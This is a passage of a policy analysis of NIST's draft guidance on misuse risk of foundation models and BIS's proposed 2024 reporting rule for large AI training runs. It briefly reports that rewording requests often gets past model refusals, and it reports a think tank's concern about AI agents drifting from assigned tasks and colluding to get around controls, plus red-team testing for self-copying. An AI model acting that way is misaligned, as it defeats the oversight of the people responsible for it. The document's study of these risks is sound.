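Next, the company estimates the baseline, meaning the harm this kind of attack already causes. The estimate should include indirect losses, such as lost business, and the cost of defences. Finally, the company estimates how much the model would change the baseline.

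The institute gave an example in which a model automates work that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk, or added harm, is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of crime that costs $400 million a year, that would be $100 million.

A model could increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and their success rate all at once. If each rose by 10%, total harm would rise by about 33%, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331.

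The institute warned that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The increase would be smaller if additional victims were harder to attack than the first ones, and larger if cheaper attacks attracted new criminals.

For rare disasters, the institute suggested multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability. If a model made a $10 billion attack more likely by half a percentage point a year, it would add $50 million a year in expected harm. The half-point figure would probably come from experts' guesses, and the institute acknowledged that there was no agreed best way to model these risks.

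The cyber appendix also describes the limits of safeguards. A request to find flaws in a program may come from a criminal or from the program's owner, so a model that refuses all such requests will hinder defenders too. The institute suggested giving verified defenders early access to a highly capable model so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It added that many organisations are slow to install repairs and some old systems can no longer receive them.

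The institute may have assembled the appendices in a hurry. It warned readers in both that section numbers and cross-references might not match the main text.

### Changes NIST did not announce

The institute changed "guidelines" to "voluntary guidelines" in the first sentence of the second draft. This did not alter the guidelines' legal status or prevent a state legislature from turning the practices into requirements, but it may have reassured companies that shared SIIA's worry that states would do so.

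The institute also narrowed the harms the draft addressed. The original introduction covered deliberate misuse "to cause harm". The new one specified harm to public safety or national security and dropped "deception and obfuscation" from its examples of misuse.

That phrase probably came from the order's description of models escaping human control, so the institute may have deleted it only as an editorial cleanup. But the deletion removed the example that most obviously covered fraud and propaganda. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society had wanted more attention to people who use models to spread falsehoods, so on this point the text moved away from what they wanted.

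#### A concession in a footnote

In a new footnote, the U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult for a company to achieve fully, and that in those cases the practices may only help the company make progress. The institute also wrote more plainly that safeguards are "often brittle" and that models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request.

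SIIA had asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance, and MIRI had wanted more candour about what was possible. The footnote partly meets both requests. But the institute did not say which objectives it meant, so a company still can't tell which ones it could reasonably expect to meet. Oddly, the institute also replaced the word "aspirational" with "target" in its definition of an objective.

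#### Protection "if necessary"

The institute changed the third objective from managing the risks of model theft to protecting the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)". It had already recommended preventing theft only where this was necessary to manage misuse. Moving that qualification into the objective's title makes sense for open models, because anyone can download their weights.

The institute also deleted the practice of comparing a model's predicted risk with the company's risk tolerance before developing the model. It still recommends that a company relying on secrecy to prevent misuse develop a model only if it can protect the model well enough, and otherwise adjust or halt the work.

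#### Fewer independent checks

In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told companies to rely on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. In January 2025, it listed independence as one factor to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. A company could now follow the guidance with a team of its own employees if they were good at the task.

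The institute also changed the purpose of sharing information about risk management. It originally wanted companies to inform people independent of the project who could hold it to account, for instance by publicly disclosing deficiencies. In the second draft, it wanted them to share the information with other developers, customers and partners to advance the science of AI safety. That may help companies learn from one another, but a business partner has less reason than an independent reviewer to expose a failure.

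### The disappearance of the risk limit

The most important unannounced change was to Practice 2.1. In the first draft, the institute asked each company to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. In the second, the institute asked companies to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities.

Under the first draft, before building its model, the company in the earlier ransomware example set a limit of two additional attacks a year, which ruled out publishing the weights. Under the second, it would plan safeguards, such as monitoring customers' accounts, for a model that is good at finding software flaws. After testing the model, it would decide whether the remaining risk was "adequately managed", without having to set a limit on attacks in advance.

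The old limit was a weak constraint because the company chose it. But the institute had listed it among the documents a company could share, and sharing it would have let outsiders compare the final decision with the original promise. A company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can more easily persuade itself that they are acceptable.

A respectable argument for the change was that risk estimates are so unreliable. The new practice resembles the capability thresholds that Schuett and his colleagues at GovAI had preferred for that reason, but the institute did not ask companies to set any thresholds.

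The second draft also softened the advice for companies that can't manage the risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had originally advised them to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a release, but the second draft dropped the option to cancel. In the appendix on safeguards, the advice to consider not developing a model became advice to consider delaying it.

The revision was not completely consistent. The institute still suggested documenting that a release was within the company's "risk tolerances", although none of the draft's practices included setting any. A company following the cyber appendix might also calculate that its model would cause $100 million of additional harm without having to say whether that was too much.

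### Which requests the second draft met

The table compares first-round requests with both drafts. "Credited in general" means that NIST announced the change and said that comments partly prompted the revision as a whole. A matching change fits a request, but NIST did not list it.

| Request | Who made it | First draft | Second draft | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use marginal risk as the standard | AI Alliance, SIIA | Compares models with existing tools | Limits the whole document to marginal risk | Credited in general |
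| Cover the whole supply chain | AI Alliance, SIIA | Briefly mentions other actors | Has a section on eight kinds of actor | Credited in general |
| Suit the guidance to open models | Omaar, SIIA | Makes some allowance in monitoring | Adds proportionate wording and staged release | Credited in general; partly met |
| Recommend research into safety methods | AI Alliance | Assumes companies will have safeguards ready or adjust their plans | Advises companies to plan research on safeguards | Matching |
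| List what a description of a test should contain | Stanford HAI | Asks for enough detail to reproduce the test | Names prompts, settings and data preparation | Matching |
| Base release decisions on capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Asks for a limit on risk | Links capabilities to safeguards, without thresholds | Matching; partly met |
| Label some practices "aspirational" | SIIA | Uses the word only for objectives | Drops the word, but concedes limits in a footnote | Matching; partly met |
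| Treat bias and other social harms as misuse risks | CDT and Data & Society, EPIC | Excludes bias and discrimination by name | Still does not cover them | Not met |

The AI Alliance claims that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", and the text mostly supports this. The institute made marginal risk its standard, gave more attention to the supply chain, and advised companies to plan research on safeguards, all of which the coalition had wanted. But it kept some guidance the coalition disliked. It still told companies to implement safeguards in proportion to misuse risk, without repeating the comparison with existing tools.

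The claim is weaker as an explanation of why the institute made the changes. SIIA had also asked the institute to consider marginal risk, pay more attention to open models and cover the supply chain, so the institute could have made the same revisions without the AI Alliance's comments.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) more cautiously describes several changes as "aligned with our earlier feedback". Its example is the added detail on timelines across a model's life, which the institute presented as an iterative process. The institute did add a figure showing when each objective applies, and advised testing during and after training and once the model is part of a product. But it had already called risk management iterative in the first draft.

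The example is also close to a request in IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, which recommended reorganising the objectives to follow a model from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The institute added the figure but kept its seven objectives, so it met that request partly at most.

In its second comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology was pleased that the institute had incorporated several of its themes. The center was right about the supply chain but gave the institute somewhat too much credit on two other points. It praised better guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, but the new passage is mainly about the costs and benefits of safeguards. It also thought the institute had made the limits of the guidance more explicit. The new draft does clarify that the guidance covers only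 marginal risk, but it no longer names bias, discrimination and hallucination as risks it leaves out.

### The comments of March 2025

CDT and the Center for AI Policy commented again in the second round. So did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biosecurity, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. None of the four is an AI developer or a trade association, so their comments are weak evidence of whether companies liked the changes. The AI Alliance's satisfaction is better evidence, at least for companies that favour open models.

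#### Restoring what the institute had weakened

The Center for AI Policy's first request was that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring it. This would have restored much of the original Practice 2.1.

The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted independent experts to have a larger role. It accepted that a company might need its own staff for work involving secrets, but did not want companies to rely only on them. It recommended consulting independent experts on threats and tests, including them in red teams, and giving independent evaluators access before release. It also wanted social scientists to take part, because they are better placed than engineers to study how criminals behave and how abusive images spread.

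#### Finding out whether safeguards work

In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the chemical and biological appendix but asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It proposed adding groups to experiments that already compare people working with and without a model, so that some participants would use a version with strong safeguards and others a version with weak ones or none. If participants did equally well with every version, the safeguards would be of little use.

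This is one of the more useful suggestions from either round, because it would measure a safeguard by its effect on what people can do. It would also be expensive, because each additional group needs enough participants to give a reliable result.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which companies would study the misuse they detected, the misuse they initially missed, and the reasons some safeguards failed. They would then update their methods and share the lessons. The institute had already recommended checking detection systems periodically, so the main addition was to learn from failures across the whole process, including the company's response.

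#### Reports, records and privacy

The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, and to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. Reporting incidents would be particularly useful when someone steals a model's weights, because other people need to know before the thief uses them, when there is no misuse to report yet.

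Both the Center for AI Policy and CDT wanted clearer advice on documentation. The Center for AI Policy asked which documents companies should share beyond their public reports. CDT wanted the institute to explain the purpose of each document, because a record for a company's own engineers needs a different form from a report for outsiders. CDT also suggested that companies consult the intended readers. Without these steps, the recommended documents could be of no use to a company's customers.

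The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) was also concerned about monitoring. Both drafts mentioned users' privacy, but CDT wanted the institute to reject indiscriminate access to people's conversations and recommend techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information. These techniques could reveal that fraud is increasing without exposing everyone's messages. But a company that wants to block a fraudster must identify the account, so aggregated information can't replace all other monitoring.

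#### Beyond deliberate misuse

Three of the groups wanted the institute to consider dangers outside its definition of misuse. The Center for AI Policy accepted the draft's focus but asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control, much as MIRI had in the first round.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wanted the second draft to recognise that an AI model could itself be an insider threat. NIST had used the term for employees who might steal or misuse a model. IST meant AI agents that have legitimate access to a company's systems, drift from their assigned task, and perhaps collude with other agents to get around controls. It admitted that research on this was still underdeveloped. The concern is reasonable, but the guidance defines misuse as deliberate human action, so covering rogue agents would have required a broader definition or a separate section.

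IST also thought agents would make it harder to assign responsibility, because each decision can influence later ones until the result has little to do with what the original deployer intended.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried about accidents, including ones the guidance might cause. Developers who felt pressure to prove that a model's biological advice worked might run dangerous experiments to do so. The AI Safety Institute had described safer substitutes as typically more valuable, but Johns Hopkins wanted it to say outright that developers should not test models by making dangerous, transmissible agents. That seems clearly right, since such a test could cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

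Johns Hopkins also wanted the guidance to cover large AI models trained specifically on biological data, which it considered the greatest source of risk from newly designed pathogens. The institute had left these models out of the appendix and consulted the public on them separately in October 2024. Johns Hopkins wanted the results added to the misuse guidance. In the meantime, it asked for more tests of whether a general-purpose model could help an untrained person use a specialised one. Developers could easily overlook that question because it falls between two sets of guidance.

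#### The business case

IST also argued that following voluntary guidelines could benefit companies financially. It suggested that careful companies would avoid lawsuits, attract staff and investors, and be better placed to win government contracts. It cited a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work that others did.

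The comparison doesn't show that responsible practices caused the higher profits, because well-managed companies may be better at both. The argument about government contracts is stronger, but only if agencies favour companies that follow the guidance.

### No final version by early 2026

NIST does not appear to have finished the misuse guidance. In March 2026, a year after the comment period ended, NIST's announcement still presented the second draft as available for public comment. Werner (2024) updated *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that month to call the guidance an active initiative, but the update is on a company blog and describes the guidance's status only as of August 2025. Neither page rules out a final version later in 2026.

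NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, and kept the March deadline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, as well as the order.

CAISI, as the institute is now called, could therefore still complete the guidance. Whether it intends to, or has chosen a replacement, is unclear. NIST has since issued a public request for information, rather than guidance, on securing AI agents, a subject IST had raised.

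## What the 2024 reporting rule would have required

The AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance left companies free to decide what to test and whom to tell. The reporting rule, which BIS proposed in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, would have made some disclosure compulsory. Companies training the largest models or acquiring the largest computing clusters would have had to notify BIS every quarter and then answer its questions. They would not have needed permission to go ahead, and BIS did not propose a safety standard for the models.

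### Who would have had to report

The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term BIS defined much as it defined US persons in the cloud customer rule. BIS noted that universities and research centers could also count as companies.

The rule would have applied to an American developer wherever its computers were. It would not have applied to a French company renting computers in Virginia, but the cloud customer rule was meant to cover that case.

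A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting an AI training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second

An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

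BIS wrote that it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but the wording covers "any AI model training run" of that size. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that companies would have applied technical criteria instead of trying to identify the dangerous models in advance. Such criteria are easier to follow, but they would have included harmless models of that size and missed smaller, dangerous ones.

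Counting the operations can also be difficult. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training and 4 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither stage does on its own. The test in Biden's order was how much computing power a model "was trained using", which suggests adding the stages together. BIS referred instead to a training run and did not say whether both stages belonged to the same run.

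### From the first notice to the last

Suppose the rule had been in force in March 2025, when an American developer decided to start a large training run that August.

| Date | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Emails BIS a notice of everything reportable it plans to do until 15 October |
| 31 May | Answers BIS's questions, if BIS sent them on 1 May (the limit is 30 days) |
| 15 July and 15 October | Sends further quarterly notices |
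| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | Confirms each quarter that it has nothing new to report, seven times in all |

If BIS found the answers incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to correct them. The developer would have 7 days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time.

The six-month look-ahead would have given BIS early warning only of training runs planned well ahead. If a developer had decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, its next notice would not have been due until 15 July. A very large cluster can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so BIS might have learned of the model only after it was trained.

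### What BIS would have asked

BIS did not publish a questionnaire with the proposal. It promised to send questions after each notice, and they had to cover at least four subjects:

- current and planned training, including physical security and cybersecurity during training
- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did to improve them
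- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

BIS attributed all four to Biden's order, but the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), lists only the first three. The fourth is the broadest, so BIS could have used it to ask about almost any danger from a model.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS said it needed red-team results on four dangers: a model helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and copying itself. Biden's order had specified the same four for the period before NIST issued its red-teaming guidance. But BIS left out the order's requirement that later tests follow that guidance, so the compulsory reports would have been less closely tied to NIST's voluntary work than Biden had planned.

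BIS also would not have required companies to conduct red-team tests. Developers would have had to report the results of any tests they had done, including unfavorable ones, so those that tested thoroughly would have had more to report. A developer that had done no tests could have complied by saying so.

### How BIS changed the order's thresholds

The table compares BIS's thresholds with the provisional ones in Biden's order.

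| | Biden's order | BIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical peak | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |

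BIS did not give a reason for any of these changes. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the cluster threshold as higher than the order's because of the faster network. That is true of a cluster in one building, but dropping the single-site condition could have extended the rule to clusters spread over several buildings. BIS may have wanted to stop companies from splitting their machines between sites to avoid reporting. However, it still required "data center networking" between the machines and did not explain whether a cable between two data centers counted.

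The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a much smaller model can be dangerous if it specialises in, for example, the genetic sequences of viruses. Moving these models to a separate survey made the rule simpler and probably kept the number of respondents down. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²³ operations in a month, which is within reach of many organisations that could never train a general model with 10²⁶ operations.

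### How many chips, and how long

The peak speed of a chip depends on its precision, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's guide to the chip. BIS excluded sparsity, so each H100 counts as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

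10²⁰ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

The H100 is twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips are enough to reach the threshold at eight bits. BIS did not say which precision to use. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been over the threshold at eight bits but under it at 16.

Chips never reach their theoretical peak for a whole training run, partly because they have to wait for data from one another. If a cluster exactly at the threshold achieves 40% of its peak, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

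10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A smaller cluster could reach the training threshold, but it would take longer. At 16-bit precision and the same 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s would need about 146 days. A developer could therefore have had to report a training run even if no one had to report the cluster, which is a good reason to have both tests.

### Models and data centers since the proposal

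BIS stated that the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power goes into AI. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. In October 2024, the month comments on the rule closed, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still listed no model believed to exceed the threshold.

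Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, so a cluster exactly at BIS's threshold would have needed about 133 days to train it at 40% of peak speed. Epoch also estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, but called the figure speculative and gave a likely range starting at 5 × 10²⁵. A 2026 Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

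Epoch's main projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its lower and higher scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's data about notable models, so they are not fully independent. Both count models, and one company may train several, so the number of companies reporting to BIS would have grown more slowly.

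Data centers have grown even faster relative to the threshold. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest one, measured in H100 equivalents, had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 2026 figure below is a projection from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The last two columns use the arithmetic above, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak.

| Largest data center | H100 equivalents | Peak operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
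|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 80,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 37 days |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 15 days |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, June 2025 | 300,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 10 days |
| Colossus 2, 2026 (projected) | 1,400,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

When BIS published the proposal, Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data center. By Epoch's rounded figure, it was just below the reporting threshold at 16-bit precision and nearly double it at 8-bit. BIS had not specified which precision to use, so whether the owner had to report could have depended on that choice.

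The times for the later data centers assume that a developer uses the whole site for one run, which may not happen. But the electricity figures support the same conclusion. At Nvidia's maximum of 700 watts each, 101,000 H100s would draw about 71 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle's computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026.

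BIS expected the thresholds to become outdated and planned to update them, as Biden had instructed, but it did not propose a schedule or formula. With the record doubling every seven months, BIS would have needed to revise the cluster threshold almost every year to keep covering only the largest sites.

### Why a defense law applied to AI

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which covers studies of industry's ability to support the national defense. The act defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and space.

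BIS had to show that AI models belonged in such a study, so it argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products work in more situations. It said other countries were building such models into their own defenses, so American suppliers would need them to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was developing the models, and whether they were reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS also said it needed to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons.

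Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) suggests that BIS emphasised national security partly because its legal authority depended on it. The questions support that reading. BIS surveys ordinarily cover employment, finances, production and supply chains, which help officials judge whether an industry can deliver. The AI questions had to cover safety tests and security, but not whether a developer could or would supply the military. Still, a defense buyer would want to know that a model is reliable and hard to steal, so the connection to national security is real, though opponents disputed it.

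The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to add the rule to its regulations on industrial surveys, 15 CFR part 702, as a new section 702.7. In July 2026, eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still ended that part at section 702.6. BIS had conducted nearly 100 industrial surveys and assessments in 30 years. A company has to respond to such a survey once BIS sends it a questionnaire, but under the AI rule it would have had to recognise that it had crossed a threshold and contact BIS itself.

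### The survey of January 2024

Before proposing the rule, BIS had already sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that it required companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, republished by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description overstated Biden's order, whose interim thresholds excluded nearly all language models.

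Three days later, the White House announced that the most powerful developers "now must share this information". BIS later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release on the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but answering it had been mandatory.

In *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the Commerce Department reported that developers had told it about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. It did not name the companies or say how many had reported. Since Epoch then knew of no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the red-team results must have concerned smaller models or ones the public did not know about.

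Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered the survey fully would have had to report only what had changed.

### Confidentiality and penalties

The information would have been valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy. Under the existing survey regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every response as confidential. It can disclose one only if its Under Secretary decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defense, and anyone who willfully breaks this rule can face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. BIS proposed that companies email their quarterly notices, including their plans for the next six months. It acknowledged that the AI reports would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

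A company that refuses to answer a survey can receive a subpoena, and then a court order if it ignores the subpoena. Wilful refusal can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 and prison, the same maximum penalties as for wrongful disclosure. A company with 100,000 H100s could easily pay the fine, so the court order and the threat of prison would have been the main deterrents. The penalties in the cloud customer rule were much heavier.

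BIS did not propose new penalties for the AI reports. Mayer Brown took the existing penalties in the survey regulations to apply to the reports. That seems right for a company that ignored BIS's questions, but it is less clear for one that never sent the first notice, because the regulations penalise people who fail to respond to a request they have received. BIS could have resolved this uncertainty by sending the company a survey.

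The existing regulations also let BIS exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. That exemption suits a new parts supplier better than a well-funded AI start-up, but BIS could have refused to grant it.

### The number of companies and the cost

When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have been uncertain how to apply the new cluster test, or reluctant to reveal what companies had told it in confidence.

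BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. For only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. BIS did not explain how it reached the total, and companies could hardly check it without seeing the questions.

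## The objections to the reporting rule and what became of it

The comment period on the reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. Three trade associations, CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for fewer reports and stronger secrecy but did not ask BIS to drop the rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to drop it. Most of the comments in favor came from organisations that worry about severe AI risks, and nearly all of them wanted BIS to collect more than it had proposed.

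### How often to report

BIS wanted notices every quarter and answers to its questions within 30 days. CCIA asked for notices once or twice a year and 60 days to answer. SIIA (2024) also wanted one or two notices a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one a year.

All three thought the work would take longer than BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. The Chamber, which had consulted its members, said a report would involve the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, as well as the lawyers who support them.

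None of the associations gave its own figure. If the work took ten times as long as BIS expected, it would still occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the cost minimal compared with the cost of building large models, which seems right. The trade groups' argument about whose time the reports would take is stronger, because a company may have only a few people who can explain its dangerous-capability tests.

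Commenters also pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether a company that had reported a computing cluster in April had to report it again in July. In the regulation's text, BIS required a notice for "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests a one-time notice. But in its explanation, BIS expected quarterly notices from everyone "with models or clusters" above the thresholds. CCIA suggested that a company with nothing new to report should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had promised something similar in its explanation but had not written it clearly into the regulation.

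#### Events between reports

The safety groups worried about what could happen between quarterly notices. MIRI (2024) wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to start a reportable training run. A developer that made the decision on 20 April would report it by the end of the month instead of waiting until 15 July. MIRI said this would also remove the incentive to start a risky run just after filing a report. In the longer term, it wanted BIS to match the reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run.

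*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written by Chaudhry (2024) for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting dangerous abilities that a company had not expected its model to have. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth organisation Encode Justice, suggested letting BIS ask questions outside the normal schedule in the two weeks before or after a large training run begins and in the two weeks before a public release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Under the rule's proposed schedule, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months.

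These requests conflict less with the trade groups' requests than they seem to. Two reports a year might be enough to follow the industry's general progress, which changes slowly, but even quarterly reports would often arrive too late to be useful in an emergency. If BIS had asked for fewer routine reports and prompt notice of a short list of clearly defined events, it would probably have received more useful warnings with less paperwork.

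### Whether computing power measures danger

Center for Data Innovation (2024) objected most directly to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The think tank agreed that the government should know more about the AI industry, but it called computing power a poor measure of risk because a model that used a great deal of it could be harmless, while a more efficient model could be dangerous and stay below the threshold. The think tank wanted BIS to use performance thresholds that would change as AI improved, and to follow the AI Safety Institute, which told developers in its draft on misuse to assess what a model can do.

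MIRI largely agreed with the criticism, although it supported the rule. It gave several reasons why a model might be more dangerous than its training suggests:

- Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.
- A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability in one area.
- Software tools and better prompts can make a finished model more capable.
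- A model can use more computing power while answering a question. OpenAI had demonstrated this with its o1 model in September 2024.

MIRI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with an eighth as much:

10²⁶ × (1/2)³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

BIS would have heard about the first model but not the second, although both could do the same things. After four years, the figure would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The effect of o1 is harder to quantify because customers decide how much computing power to spend on a question after training ends, and a training threshold cannot count that computing power.

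#### The trouble with performance thresholds

A performance threshold would avoid these problems but create others. BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months before they began, when a developer could estimate how many operations it would use but could not yet test the model. A performance threshold would also reward developers for not testing, because they would not know that their models had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation did not suggest which tests or scores BIS should use.

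The comparison with the AI Safety Institute is also weaker than it appears. The institute was advising developers on how to handle a model whose abilities they had forecast or measured, while BIS first needed a way to decide who had to report. It could use computing power to decide that and then ask about abilities, which is roughly what it proposed to do by requesting red-team test results.

MIRI similarly called computing power an imperfect measure but the best available. The Center for AI Policy supported it as an interim threshold, and Encode Justice wanted BIS to review the thresholds twice a year and move away from computing power as soon as a better measure existed.

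But BIS and its supporters had opposite changes to the thresholds in mind. BIS expected that updating them might limit the number of companies that had to report, which implies raising them. MIRI thought algorithmic progress might require BIS to lower them. The choice depends on the purpose of the rule. With a higher threshold, BIS could focus on the few most advanced developers, while a lower one would let it keep track of models with a particular level of dangerous ability, even after many companies could build them. BIS gave both reasons for the rule, so it could have defended either change.

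#### Counting the operations

SIIA and CCIA were more concerned that companies would count operations differently. Both recommended the method that members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed on after BIS's January survey. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and BIS had told companies to count this as two operations. Without that instruction, one company could have reported twice as many operations as another for the same training run. CCIA also found the definition of "training" unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

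Encode Justice raised a related problem with models trained "primarily" on biological data, for which Biden had set a much lower threshold. One developer might train a model on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, while another uses 200 units, 80 of them biological. If "primarily" means more than half, only the first model would be subject to the lower threshold, although the second was trained on more biological data. Encode Justice suggested a stated percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and acknowledged that both had flaws. BIS had left these models to a separate survey, so it could have fixed the definition there.

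### The Defense Production Act in peacetime

The most serious legal objection was that Biden had used the wrong law. In its call for withdrawal, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) accused BIS of abusing the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) had already made the foundation's case to a House subcommittee in March, arguing in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* that the act lets a president centrally plan industry without enough checks or transparency. In an Americans for Prosperity statement on Biden's order, Kimbrell argued that the act was meant for war or national emergency and that emergency powers should be temporary. The 20 Republican attorneys general who wrote to Commerce in February had also argued that the act did not let a president supervise a new technology.

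The foundation's concern about emergency powers applies more to the act's drastic power to make a factory put government contracts ahead of its other customers than to the power BIS was using, which was to collect information. That power expressly includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The passage that BIS quoted in the Federal Register does not mention war or an emergency, and BIS had been conducting such surveys in peacetime for decades.

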